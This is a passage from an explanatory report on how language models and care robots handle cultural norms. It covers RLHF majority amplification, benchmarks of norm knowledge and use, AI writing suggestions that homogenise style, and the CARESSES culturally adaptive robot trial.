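If the original model gave A and B equally often and the penalty weight is 1, the odds are 7 to 3 and the tuned model gives A 70% of the time, just as the raters would. With a weight of 0.1, the exponent is 10. The odds become about 4,784 to 1, and the model gives A 99.98% of the time. Smaller majorities grow as well:

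| Raters who prefer A | Model gives A, weight 1 | Model gives A, weight 0.5 | Model gives A, weight 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that with no penalty, the model would only ever give the majority's reply. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general name for this kind of training.) The paper defines a "preference matching" model as one that gives each reply as often as the reward model's preferences imply. A penalty weight of 1 achieves this here only because the original model was neutral. If the original model had already given the plain yes nine times out of ten, the tuned model would give it about 95% of the time.

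Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the rated pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed that this method has the same best solution under the same assumptions, so the same arithmetic applies. Gohari Sadr and colleagues used it to teach Llama 3 8B taarof. In all their training pairs, the preferred response followed the Persian norm, so the amplification strengthened taarof instead of weakening it.

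The 99.98% figure comes from a calculation that assumes only two possible replies, a reward model that fits the ratings exactly, and training that reaches the best solution. Real prompts have many possible replies, reward models make errors, and developers may stop training early, so the figure does not predict how any product will behave.

The calculation also assumes that nothing in the prompt distinguishes one group of users from another, and this assumption matters most for cultural norms. The Bradley-Terry model represents only the 70:30 split, not the reason for it. Every rater may have been torn between the replies, or the 30% may all have been Iranians who wanted the ritual refusal. In the second case, Iranian users would almost never get the reply that their own group chose. The same could happen to any outnumbered group, such as autistic raters who prefer plain wording. If the prompt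 does identify the group, for example because it is in Persian, the reward model can learn a separate gap for that group. But the same arithmetic applies within the group, so Iranians who dislike taarof would almost never get the reply they prefer. Some training methods are meant to preserve several views, but the ordinary procedure pushes towards one.

### Models know most of the norms

*CultureForest* (2026) separates knowing social norms from applying them more clearly than most tests do. It uses 5,378 everyday scenarios set in 53 countries and regions, which GPT-4.1 wrote from norms in the Cultural Atlas, an Australian reference website. Each scenario involves three norms and comes in three forms. In the easiest, the model picks the best of four actions. In the next, it judges each action separately and has to get all four right. In the hardest, it writes its own answer without any options,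 and a small classifier labels that answer as satisfying, violating or neutral on each norm. These open answers get a score from −100 to 100, not a percentage.

| Model | Picks the best action (%) | Judges all four correctly (%) | Open answer (−100 to 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 94 | 40 | 52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92 | 53 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 94 | 49 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96 | 51 | 57 |
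| DeepSeek V3 | 94 | 25 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (thinking) | 94 | 42 | 48 |
| OpenAI o3 | 92 | 51 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 52 | 56 |

The leading models score so close to the ceiling on multiple choice that the test barely distinguishes them. Even the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 81%. Models have therefore reduced ignorance of well-documented norms more than any other failure. Some ignorance probably remains despite these scores, because a model can often pick the right action by eliminating the others. The team also tested knowledge by asking models whether a norm was true and whether its opposite was true. GPT-5.2 scored lowest of the leading models on this measure, yet it was the most accurate at judging the four actions.

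Gohari Sadr and colleagues built their test from 30 types of taarof described in 15 academic and cultural sources, and five native speakers with relevant expertise reviewed the scenes. The team also gave a sample of 30 scenes to 33 people. Those of Iranian heritage met the expectation in 60% of the scenes that called for taarof, and non-Iranians in 42%, about the same as the best model. The results suggest that even the models of 2024 had learned more about taarof than their answers showed, because they did better in Persian and Llama 3 8B gained 20 percentage points from seeing just 12 worked examples. Naming the country did little to bring out this knowledge, since deleting the words "in Iran" from the English scenes hardly changed the scores of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku or DeepSeek V3.

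Some of the correct answers were also based on the wrong reasons. GPT-4o met the expectation in 44% of scenes when the other person was a woman and in 31% when it was a man. In one scene, a female friend offers to pay for dinner. GPT-4o insisted on paying, as taarof requires, but explained that it was customary for the man to pay, although the taarof norm in that scene applies to men and women alike. A score based only on the model's actions would count this response as correct despite the stereotype.

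### Knowing a norm without using it

When models write their own answers in CultureForest, they seldom recommend anything offensive. On the strictest norms, GPT-5.2's answers satisfied the norm in 66% of cases and violated it in about 0.5%. The remaining third were neutral. For example, a model asked what to take to a dinner can recommend "something thoughtful", which is safe advice but little help to a guest who must avoid certain gifts. Neutral answers were more common on strict norms, where mistakes would be most serious, than on flexible ones. The neutral label is rough, though, because it also covers sensible short answers that address two of the three norms and leave out the other.

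Newer models have not consistently reduced this failure. Claude's score on open answers rose by 12 points between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6, but GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-4.1, and DeepSeek's score fell slightly. The highest score came from o3, a 2025 model. Longer reasoning before answering helped only modestly. The test is from June 2026 and predates the current leading models, which may well do better.

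Users in some countries get much less specific answers than users in others. The gap between GPT-5.2's best and worst countries was 15 points on multiple-choice questions but 83 points on open-ended ones. Different models ranked the countries in much the same order, so a user who gets poor answers from one assistant is unlikely to get much better ones from another. Part of the gap may come from the test, which has only about a hundred questions per country, and some norms are harder than others to work into an answer.

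*NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple remedy in which a model lists the relevant norms before the user gets an answer. Using 483 questions from the existing SafeWorld dataset, it measured how often an answer included at least one norm from the dataset's reference list. Answers from Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, did so 52% of the time when it answered directly and 75% of the time when it first listed the norms and then answered with the list in view. The list came from the model itself, so the model must have had the relevant knowledge but not used it when answering directly. Asking it to reason in general terms first raised the figure only to 58%, so most of the gain came from asking specifically about norms.

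Zhang and colleagues then trained a larger model, with 9 billion parameters, to write such lists. This raised the figure to 77%, compared with 73% for the same model without the training. Two human annotators who checked 50 of the scenarios found the trained version no better than the untrained one with three examples in its prompt. Both did much better than direct answers, so most of the improvement came from the listing step.

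The remedy did not help on every dataset. On CultureBank, the list from the untrained 4B model lowered the figure from 81% to 70%. Scoring may explain part of the drop, because when a list failed, Zhang and colleagues gave a zero on CultureBank but let the model answer directly on SafeWorld. The benefit also tended to shrink with larger models, and the largest they tested had 27 billion parameters. The leading commercial models may already do much of what the remedy does, without a separate step.

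### Generic politeness

The ratings stage may help explain why unprompted answers are so bland. *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general reward models, which developers use to score answers of all kinds, can identify culturally appropriate behaviour. In one case, colleagues at a German workplace give a departing employee a present. According to the test, the employee should open it in front of everyone, but the general reward models scored an answer higher if the employee thanked the group warmly and saved the present for later.

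Yuan and colleagues built a test called NormCompass from 222 scenarios in 19 cultures. Language models wrote and revised each scenario until another model could infer the norm from the clues without the text giving it away. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the norm, graded answers from 1 to 5 and agreed with human graders about as well as they agreed with each other. The researchers had reward models choose the best of 16 answers to each scenario. Random choices averaged 3.60, and those of seven general reward models averaged between 3.60 and 3.83. A reward model with 4 billion parameters that the researchers trained on cultural examples averaged 3.92, beating the best general one, which had 70 billion. On the CultureForest questions, random choice scored 57, every general reward model scored between 54 and 56, and the cultural one scored 60.

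The cultural model had an advantage on NormCompass because it learned from grades given by the same kind of automatic judge that marked the test. CultureForest uses a different judge, so its result is better evidence. The differences between reward models are small, but training can make them larger. When Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to score highly on a general reward model, its CultureForest score fell from 56 to 24, but its NormCompass grade rose from 3.27 to 3.52. These opposite results make it hard to say that such training damages cultural behaviour in general.

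The German case also complicates the common criticism that language models favour Western norms. Germany is a Western country, yet the reward models preferred a tactful reserve that would be acceptable in many offices to the German norm. These models may favour a generic politeness that fits some Western countries better than others.

In *Cultural Compass*, Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) nevertheless found a regional pattern. They distinguished norms between people, which an assistant should know when it gives advice, from norms for how the assistant should treat the user. For each norm in an existing collection, they generated 40 prompts, varying the kind of help the user wanted, whether the prompt named the country, and how the norm came up. In some prompts, the user broke the norm or nudged the assistant to break it. One language model identified the norms that applied to each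 prompt, and another judged whether the answer broke them.

| Model | Bad advice, country not named | Bad advice, country named | Own conduct, country not named | Own conduct, country named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

All three models broke fewer norms of countries such as the US, the UK, Sweden and New Zealand than of countries such as China and South Korea. Only Gemini did much better when the country was named. The violation rates are far higher than the 1% or less that leading models had in CultureForest, but this doesn't show that newer models have improved, because many of the prompts were designed to provoke violations and the two tests define a violation differently. Cheng and colleagues ran each prompt once and did not have human experts check the automatic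 judges. If a judge has the same gaps in knowledge as the models it marks, the real regional difference could be larger or smaller than the measured one. The collection consists mainly of norms for how people treat each other, so the figures for the assistants' own conduct depend heavily on which of these norms the judge treats as applying to a machine.

### The right norm for the wrong person

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their method with a user who asks for advice about sunscreen. The direct answer covers sunscreen, while the answer with a list of norms adds recommendations about culturally suitable clothing. A tourist might be grateful for this, but a lifelong resident who long ago decided how to dress might not.

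*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tested how models handle conflicts between a social norm and a personal preference, using a collection of scenarios called PACT. At an Indian dinner, for instance, guests are expected to wait for the host, but one of them would like to start while the food is hot. The model has to choose between following the norm and allowing the preference. Zhang and colleagues took their training norms from PACT, but used only the statements in favour of the norm.

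The models differed widely. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.4-mini allowed the preference most often. Mistral 7B nearly always chose the norm, even when both people in the scenario preferred to ignore it, like the reluctant veil-wearers Bicchieri describes. On average, models allowed preferences more often in Western, English-speaking and Latin American settings than in most of Asia, the Middle East and North Africa. They also favoured the norm most when both people came from the same country, so an Indian who wants to break an Indian custom at home would get less support than a foreign guest with the same wish.

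Disagreement within these countries about their own norms weakens the case for such strictness. Borah and colleagues asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the UK and the US what they would do in 63 scenarios and what was socially appropriate. People agreed least about scenarios set in their own country, perhaps because they know the exceptions at home but share a simplified picture of other countries. Participants in Brazil and India also said they would act more freely than they thought was appropriate, so a model that had learned only what is appropriate would be wrong about what they wanted.

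Models often chose the same option as the majority of participants but were poor at showing where people disagreed. The highest correlation between variation in the models' answers and variation in the participants' was 0.24. One would expect this result from pooling ratings, although the study did not trace the models' behaviour to their ratings. Tuning made Llama more willing to allow preferences and Mistral less willing.

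Telling a model who the user is didn't reliably help. When Borah and colleagues gave the models a participant's country, age and gender, OLMo and Qwen came closer to the rates at which people chose the preference, but DeepSeek moved further away.

The scenarios allow only two choices, but a tactful guest could instead ask the host whether to begin. GPT-4o generated the preferences. Most of the models are small, although larger ones showed similar tendencies. Borah and colleagues did not compare older and newer versions of the same model, so their study provides no good evidence that newer models are less likely to apply a norm to the wrong person.

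### Suggestions that change the writer

All these tests measure the model's answers. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha instead studied how a model's suggestions affect people's own writing. Their 60 Indian and 58 American participants wrote in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-4o of up to ten words, in grey after the cursor, and could accept one by pressing tab.

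The model's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. The suggestions adapted once a writer had typed enough to make the Indian context clear. The model again had knowledge that it didn't use by default, and here the user had to supply the context before it did.

Indians accepted more of the suggestions, which made up about 53% of their finished text, compared with 42% for Americans. They also edited the suggestions in more of their texts. Suggestions cut writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, a difference that could easily be chance. The study's claim that Americans benefited more needs some care, because their advantage was in the speed gained per accepted suggestion, in a comparison that left out texts with more than seven accepted suggestions.

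Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the two groups' writing converged by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, then measuring how similar the lists were. The average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. To see which group had moved towards the other, they compared aided writers in one country with unaided writers in the other. Aided Indians moved towards unaided Americans by 0.22 standard deviations, and aided Americans moved towards unaided Indians by 0.12. Both effects are small, and the significance tests overstate their certainty because each text appears in dozens of pairs that the tests treat as independent.

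A simple classifier could tell Indian from American emails 83% of the time when people wrote unaided, but only 60% of the time when they had suggestions. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the aided emails. The emails mentioned no national dishes or festivals, so the difference that disappeared was mostly in manner. Correcting Indian writers' grammar doesn't explain the change, since suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount for Indians and Americans. But with only 65 aided emails, the 60% is a rough estimate.

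The content changed as well. Indians who described Diwali unaided wrote about worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Those given suggestions wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which would describe Christmas equally well. Changes in the topics people chose were less clear. Three of the 36 aided Indians named sushi as a favourite food and none of the 24 unaided ones did, while the share who chose Christmas hardly differed.

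Both groups accepted so many words from the same model that their writing was bound to converge somewhat. American texts also became more like one another, by about as much as Indian texts did. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a general pull towards GPT-4o's style than of a pull towards American style, though GPT-4o's style seems to have been closer to the Americans' own. Unlike Agarwal and colleagues' participants, people who use a chatbot can tell it how they want to sound, but autocomplete in an email program may not offer that choice. Like Sakai and colleagues' experiment, this one didn't test whether the change lasts.

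## How does a robot adapt to a user's culture, and does it help?

A robot can misjudge a user by assuming that what is true of a cultural group is true of each member. In the CARESSES project, engineers and nursing researchers tried to avoid this mistake by building a care robot that treated its cultural knowledge as a guess and checked it with the user. The project, led by the University of Genoa with six European and three Japanese partners in total, began in January 2017, ran for 37 months and ended with a randomised trial in care homes. The robot predates the widespread use of language models, and its technology is now outdated, since it spoke prepared sentences and listened for keywords. The trial still matters because it compared a culturally adaptive robot with a similar one that had little cultural knowledge, and because its participants were the people such robots are meant for.

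### An idea from nursing

The project's design aim, cultural competence, is a concept from nursing. *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (Bruno, Chong and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the capacity to give effective care that takes account of people's cultural beliefs, behaviour and needs. In the nursing model the paper follows, carers develop it from awareness of their own cultural background, knowledge of other groups, and the sensitivity to build trust. Bruno and colleagues argue that earlier assistive robots dealt only with what to do for people and did it the same way for everyone.

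Nursing experts wrote imaginary scenes to show what a better robot would do. In one, a robot meets Mrs Christou, a 75-year-old who moved from Cyprus to the UK at 20. It hugs her and asks whether she would like to be called Kyria Maria, a respectful form of address for an older woman. In another, a robot offers to help Mrs Yamada phone her family. It avoids direct questions, mentions that a video call is possible, and watches her face for a reaction. Bruno and colleagues suggest that knowing a user's culture could also help a robot recognise objects. If it can't tell whether a purple object in the fridge is liver or an aubergine, knowing that the household is vegetarian makes aubergine more likely.

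In nursing, "cultural awareness" means that nurses are supposed to examine their own background, because people who take their own manners for granted easily misjudge others. The robot version leaves this out, and in the scene with Mrs Christou the term refers instead to her attachment to Cypriot customs. A robot has no upbringing to examine, so its designers would have to examine their own.

### Three layers of knowledge

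In *Encoding Guidelines for a Culturally Competent Robot for Elderly Care*, Sgorbissa, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2018) explain how the team turned nursing advice into software. The nursing researchers drew up guidelines from published research, observation in care homes and their scenes. Each guideline names a situation, a cultural group, a topic or rule, some sentences for the robot to say, and a rough likelihood that the guideline fits a member of the group. For example, the robot nods by moving its head up and down for an English user and from side to side for an Indian user, but it asks everybody for permission before entering a bedroom.

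The knowledge base has three layers. The first is the same for all users and contains general concepts, such as hobbies, films, greetings and speech volume, and the links between them. The second attaches likelihoods and sentences to these concepts for each culture (English, Indian and Japanese). The third holds facts about the individual. For example, the cultural layer lists love stories as a likely interest for an Indian woman and bridge as an unlikely one, but Mrs Chaterjee, an invented user, loves bridge and doesn't care for love stories. Her own preferences take priority.

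Exact likelihoods are hard to find, so the team used verbal ratings and converted them to numbers:

| Rating | Likelihood |
| --- | --- |
| Very low | 0.05 |
| Low | 0.1 |
| Medium | 0.2 |
| High | 0.4 |
| Very high | 0.7 |

The scale is cautious. Even a "high" rating means that the guideline probably doesn't fit a given member of the group.

Using likelihoods for both tastes and manners makes the software simpler but doesn't record how bad a mistake would be. A resident will be bored for a minute if the robot wrongly guesses that she likes cricket, but she may not want it back if it greets her in a way she finds disrespectful. A likelihood also doesn't separate what people in a group usually do from what they think one ought to do, and Bicchieri's analysis suggests that a model of social expectations needs both.

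### Guess, ask, update

The robot follows a procedure called ADORE (assess, do, observe, revise, evaluate). If Mrs Chaterjee mentions films, the robot looks up related topics and picks the most likely one, Bollywood films (assess). It asks whether she likes them (do), listens to her answer (observe) and stores the result (revise). In the nursing version, "evaluate" means judging the effect on the person by ethical principles, but in the software it became a set of timing rules, such as suggesting films only in the afternoon.

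A clear yes sets the personal value for a topic to 1, a clear no sets it to 0, and an answer such as "sometimes" sets it somewhere in between. A robot could weigh an unclear answer using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, although 0.7 is also the project's value for "very high". A robot starts with a probability of 0.7 that a resident likes a topic. She gives a cool reply, something like "it's all right". Suppose people give such a reply with probability 0.1 if they like the topic and 0.8 if they don't. Then

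P(likes it, given a cool reply) = (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.07 / 0.31 ≈ 0.23

So a single lukewarm answer is enough to cast doubt on the robot's cultural guess. A robot with no cultural knowledge, starting from 0.5, would drop to 0.11. After a second lukewarm answer, the robot with cultural knowledge would be at about 0.04 and the one without at about 0.02, which makes no practical difference. Cultural knowledge therefore matters most at the first meeting and for topics that nobody has raised yet.

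The example also shows how an adaptive robot can still apply a single social script. Suppose the resident grew up in a family where enthusiasm sounded greedy, and she gives a cool reply half the time even to things she loves. Replacing 0.1 with 0.5 in the formula gives 0.59, so the robot should barely change its estimate. To interpret her correctly, it needs to know how people like her answer questions as well as what they prefer. The rule that Sgorbissa and colleagues describe doesn't account for this, because it counts a clear no as 0 whoever says it. Navid's great-aunt might refuse a cup of tea expecting a second offer, and the robot would record that she doesn't want tea.

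### From one answer to related topics

The robot also uses an answer on one topic to revise its guesses about others, a process the project calls propagation. It does this with a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities in which new evidence about one item changes the rest. When Mrs Chaterjee says she likes bridge, the robot raises its estimates for card games and for English hobbies in general.

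An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 20% of a group like card games, and 40% of these people like bridge, compared with 2.5% of everyone else. Overall, 10% of the group like bridge, which is "low" on the project's scale. But once a resident says she likes bridge, the probability that she likes card games in general rises from 0.2 to (0.2 × 0.4) / 0.1, or 0.8. The robot can then suggest rummy without first working through a list of hobbies.

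The robot's inferences depend on the links in the network, many of which involve nationality. In one demonstration, the robot greets Kabir, an invented Indian user, with a namaste and talks about traditional Indian clothes. Kabir mentions wearing a kimono, and the robot later asks him about Japanese breakfasts, because his answers about clothes and hobbies make it seem more likely that he likes Japanese food. This is more flexible than a fixed label, and a wrong guess leads to only one odd question. But the robot has mostly replaced assumptions about Indian tastes with assumptions about Japanese ones, and Kabir may just find kimonos comfortable.

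The procedure in the demonstration didn't include observing Kabir's reaction to the namaste, so if he had disliked the greeting, the robot couldn't have learned from it. The robot had more difficulty correcting its manners than its topics, because the user had to put the objection into words.

### A control robot that also learned

Researchers need a comparison robot without cultural knowledge to test whether that knowledge helps. Recchiuto, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Designing an Experimental and a Reference Robot*, found this robot as hard to design as the adaptive one, because engineers could unintentionally build their own manners into a supposedly neutral machine. Medical ethics also ruled out making it bad on purpose, since a trial is fair to its participants only if the researchers don't know which version is better.

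Both robots were Peppers, a humanoid model about 120 centimetres tall, and had the same functions. The team made all the likelihoods equal in the control robot. For example, in a diagram of topics related to religion for an Indian user, values between 0.007 and 0.84 all became 0.5. The control robot used only general sentences, kept conversations at a general level, and didn't carry answers over to related topics. But it did remember and act on what users told it about themselves.

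Recchiuto and colleagues show both robots talking to Mrs Smith, a fictional English woman. The control robot greets her with a namaste, calls her "auntie", stands close, speaks loudly and suggests the Japanese film *Rashomon*. The adaptive robot waves, keeps its distance, asks whether to call her Mrs Smith, and suggests *The Ladykillers*, an English comedy. Mrs Smith gets to watch *The Ladykillers* with either robot, but with the control robot she has to search a list for it.

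The control robot chose at random among English, Indian and Japanese behaviour, so it did not impose one social script. A commercial robot has a single default. An English default would have suited Mrs Smith about as well as the adaptive robot did, but it would have suited an Indian resident worse than the control robot, whose random choices were sometimes right. The trial could therefore show whether informed guesses work better than random ones, but not whether an adaptive robot works better than the one-script robot most people would otherwise get.

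Recchiuto and colleagues also expected the two robots to become more alike with use. After enough conversation, the robots would act almost entirely on what the user had told them rather than on cultural guesses. This is a good safeguard against treating people as typical members of a group, but it makes a difference between the robots harder to detect at the end of a trial.

### The 2019 trial

In *The CARESSES study protocol*, Papadopoulos, Hill and colleagues (2020) planned for 45 residents, 15 from each culture. They did not base this sample size on a statistical power calculation, because nobody knew how large an effect would be worthwhile. They had two robots in England and three in Japan.

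*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) took place in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. Staff nominated 134 residents, of whom 99 were eligible, 45 agreed to take part, 35 started and 33 finished. The most common reason for refusing was tiredness. The 33 who finished were 82 years old on average, and 15 described themselves as English, 15 as Indian and 3 as Japanese. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about Japanese residents. The Indian participants all lived in care homes in England and spoke English.

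The researchers randomly assigned residents to one of three groups. Among those who finished, 12 had the adaptive robot, 11 had the control robot, and 10 had their usual care with no robot. Both people who dropped out after starting had the control robot. Neither the residents nor the staff knew which version a resident had.

Residents with a robot had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks, and spent the first session learning to use it. They could talk with the robot, listen to music, watch videos, play games or call relatives. The adaptive robot began with topics its knowledge base rated as likely. For English residents these included football, Hollywood films and the Second World War, which could be seen as stereotyping. In the second week, both versions of the robot began to adjust to the individual. The trial didn't test the cultural rules about distance, because the robots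 stayed in one place for safety and residents decided how close to them that would be.

The researchers measured health with the SF-36, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, and loneliness with an eight-question scale. Residents with a robot also rated its cultural competence. The table shows average scores at the start and end of the trial, except that residents first rated cultural competence after one week.

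| | Adaptive robot (12 people) | Control robot (11 people) | Usual care (10 people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional wellbeing (0 to 100) | 83.0 → 89.3 | 74.2 → 74.9 | 82.8 → 67.6 |
| Activities not limited by emotional problems (0 to 100) | 86.1 → 90.3 | 87.9 → 60.6 | 73.3 → 53.3 |
| Social functioning (0 to 100) | 83.3 → 74.0 | 77.3 → 79.6 | 86.3 → 76.3 |
| Overall mental health (0 to 100) | 77.6 → 78.4 | 73.5 → 68.0 | 76.2 → 63.3 |
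| Loneliness (8 to 32, lower is better) | 14.9 → 14.3 | 18.8 → 17.2 | 15.7 → 16.5 |
| Perceived cultural competence (0 to 28) | 20.83 → 22.42 | 19.45 → 21.27 | not measured |

Adjusted for starting scores, emotional wellbeing was significantly better with the adaptive robot than with usual care (p = .019), as it was in the two robot groups combined (p = .031). Loneliness and physical health did not differ significantly. Science Focus' *'Culturally competent' robot improves mental health in the elderly* reported the improvement in its headline and credited the culturally competent robot.

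### Was it the culture or the robot?

The trial doesn't fully support the headline. Besides cultural adaptation, residents in the adaptive-robot group had up to 18 hours with a novel machine, music, games, video calls with relatives, and researchers close by. Residents in the usual-care group had none of this, and Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may have felt worse because they had hoped for a robot. Any of these differences could affect how people feel, so a comparison with usual care can't isolate the effect of cultural adaptation.

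The control robot provides the comparison that matters, because it offered the same company and activities and also learned individual preferences. The gap between the adaptive robot and usual care has two parts:

(adaptive − usual care) = (adaptive − control robot) + (control robot − usual care)

The 21.5-point gap in the average change in emotional wellbeing is the sum of 5.6 and 15.9 points. The 15.9 points, roughly three quarters of the gap, appeared with a robot that had no special knowledge of the resident's culture. Most of the gap exists because the usual-care group's average fell by 15.2 points. The spread of scores in that group more than doubled, which suggests that a few people declined steeply. In a group of ten, one resident whose score drops by 60 points lowers the average by 6.

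Culture could explain at most the other 5.6 points, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Papadopoulos and colleagues do not report a test comparing emotional wellbeing between the two robot groups. A simple comparison of groups this small would detect a medium-sized difference only about one time in five. Their finding is therefore compatible with either a worthwhile benefit from cultural adaptation or no benefit.

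The best sign of a benefit is in the scores for emotional problems that limit daily activities, which got much worse with the control robot and slightly better with the adaptive one. This difference was close to significant (p = .066). But social functioning showed the opposite pattern, and loneliness fell more with the control robot. When a small trial uses many scales, some will favour each side by chance. Two of the 24 tests against usual care in the published tables were significant at the 5% threshold, and about one would be on average even if the robots had no effect.

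Papadopoulos and colleagues report the same statistic for two different comparisons of overall mental health. Their discussion gives F = 3.836 and p = .065 for the adaptive robot against the control robot. Their results table gives those numbers for the adaptive robot against usual care, a comparison for which the discussion gives F = 4.249 and p = .054. The table is probably correct, because its effect size (a partial eta squared of .168) is what F = 3.836 produces with the 22 people in the adaptive and usual-care groups. With the 23 people who had a robot, it would be .161. The nearly significant advantage over the control robot is therefore probably a mistake in the text. Neither p value is below the 5% threshold.

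Another difficulty is that residents rated the two robots similarly. By the end, the adaptive robot averaged 22.42 out of 28 for cultural competence and the control robot 21.27. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about 2 points in the control robot's favour to about 4 in the adaptive robot's. Papadopoulos and colleagues write that scores improved more in the adaptive group. That holds for three of the questionnaire's four parts, but the total rose less for the adaptive robot (1.59 points) than for the control robot (1.82).

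So residents may hardly have noticed the feature the trial was designed to test. Each met only one robot and had nothing to compare it with, whereas Salem and colleagues' participants were reacting to a specific difference in how a robot apologised. If the two versions seemed about equally competent to the people using them, a large effect of cultural competence on wellbeing would be surprising, although a robot's manners could in principle improve someone's mood without the person noticing.

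### What language models changed

In *Diversity-aware social robots meet people*, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa (2022) extend the Genoa group's work beyond culture. They propose a robot that also takes account of age, gender, disability and sexual orientation, using the same system of likelihoods. They reject the common shortcut of describing each country by a few scores, such as its degree of individualism, because no set of scores captures what a wedding means to an Italian or an Indian. They also argue that a robot cannot realistically learn everything about a person from data. Knowledge about groups gives it a starting point, so it can learn about individuals faster.

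That argument is sound when the starting guess is roughly right. In the earlier example, however, a single cool reply had a larger effect than starting with a cultural guess of 0.7 instead of no guess. Group knowledge saves the robot a few questions on each topic. How useful this is depends on how tiring people find the questions and how bad the first mistakes are. Recchiuto and Sgorbissa offer a design but no experiment that measures either.

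Grassi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa (2024), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Human-Robot Interaction with Nuances for Diversity Awareness*, then connected the system to language models. The hand-built knowledge base still steers the conversation from topic to topic, but GPT-4 Turbo writes the replies in place of the prepared sentences. GPT-3.5 Turbo identifies the topic and whether the user's answer is positive. Both models are now long out of date. The instructions to GPT-4 Turbo include the user's nationality, health, surroundings and time of day. The system randomly selects which of these the model must mention. It made nationality compulsory in about 8% of the instructions and usually left the choice to the model.

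A nurse brings up a patient's background when it bears on the care, not at random. The details of a user's background also didn't have to come from the user. Grassi and colleagues say that they currently set these details according to where the robot is deployed, and that the details do not change. Recchiuto and Sgorbissa's leading example is Mayra, an invented Sri Lankan woman living in Genoa. A robot that took her nationality from its location would get it wrong.

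One social norm in the instructions applies to everybody. If the user sounds aggressive, the robot has to reply aggressively. Some people might enjoy this as banter, but a frightened or confused care-home resident probably wouldn't. The rule seldom took effect in testing, because GPT-4 Turbo recognised only 15 of 100 supposedly aggressive lines as aggressive.

The larger change is in where the cultural content comes from. In CARESSES, a nurse could find the sentence about English breakfasts and correct it. In the newer system, the developers enter a word such as "Italian" and the language model generates the content from it, so nobody can look up what effect the word had. The word may often have no effect, since Gohari Sadr and colleagues found that naming the country did little to make several models follow Iranian manners.

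A language model can understand much more of what people say than CARESSES could. A resident might explain that she used to love films but that her husband always chose them. CARESSES had to reduce such an answer to a number between 0 and 1, whereas a current model could ask which films she would have chosen. It also has some knowledge of hundreds of cultures, while the CARESSES team wrote guidelines for three.

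Grassi and colleagues tested the system with 300 scripted lines. They measured how often it used each kind of information, whether it recognised topics and tones, and how fast it replied. They left the study of users' experience to later work. They also lent a small robot to a paraplegic woman for six days. She talked to it for one to three hours each day, exchanged 1,003 turns of conversation, and said she had formed a friendship with it. The robot clearly held her interest, but with one user and no comparison, we can't tell whether its cultural knowledge contributed.

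Abbo and Belpaeme tested language models in *Values in Social Robots* and found a leaning towards Western values that varied from model to model. They plan a home robot that learns its users' values over time, and are considering a separate formal model of those values so that people can check the robot's reasoning, as they could with the CARESSES knowledge base. They have not yet run their planned user studies.

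A developer can also adapt an assistant to what is known about each user instead of guessing from the user's culture. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) describes Robin, a language-model assistant that runs on Amazon smart speakers in the flats of older people in an assisted-living community. Robin checks in with each resident twice a day at times the resident has chosen. Its developers give it the community's activity calendar and a profile of each resident's hobbies and preferences. If a profile says that a resident celebrates Diwali, Robin doesn't have to estimate how likely that is from the fact that she is Indian.

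Profiles work better for tastes than for manners, though. Most people can list their hobbies, but few would think to mention that they refuse tea once before accepting it, because people follow familiar scripts without noticing. A robot that starts with the individual will still have a default way of offering tea that comes from some culture.

### Larger trials

No larger trial of a culturally adaptive robot seems to have appeared since 2021, and the closest studies cover other questions. *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people* (Satake, 2026) draws on focus groups and home use in the UK and Japan to examine whether older people find such a robot acceptable, but not whether it reduces loneliness. Murayama and Takase ran a randomised trial of whether social robots relieved loneliness in older Japanese people living at home, but did not test whether adapting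 the robots to a culture made any difference.

USTP's *CARING-AI* project, which involves researchers in Canada and several European countries, is developing culturally adaptive robots for older migrants, whose nationality is an especially poor guide to their preferences. Someone like Mrs Christou, who has spent 55 of her 75 years in the UK, may prefer Cypriot forms of address but British customs in nearly everything else. The project runs from February 2026 to July 2028. The researchers plan to develop the robots with their users and then test them in proof-of-concept studies, which are usually too small to settle whether an intervention works.

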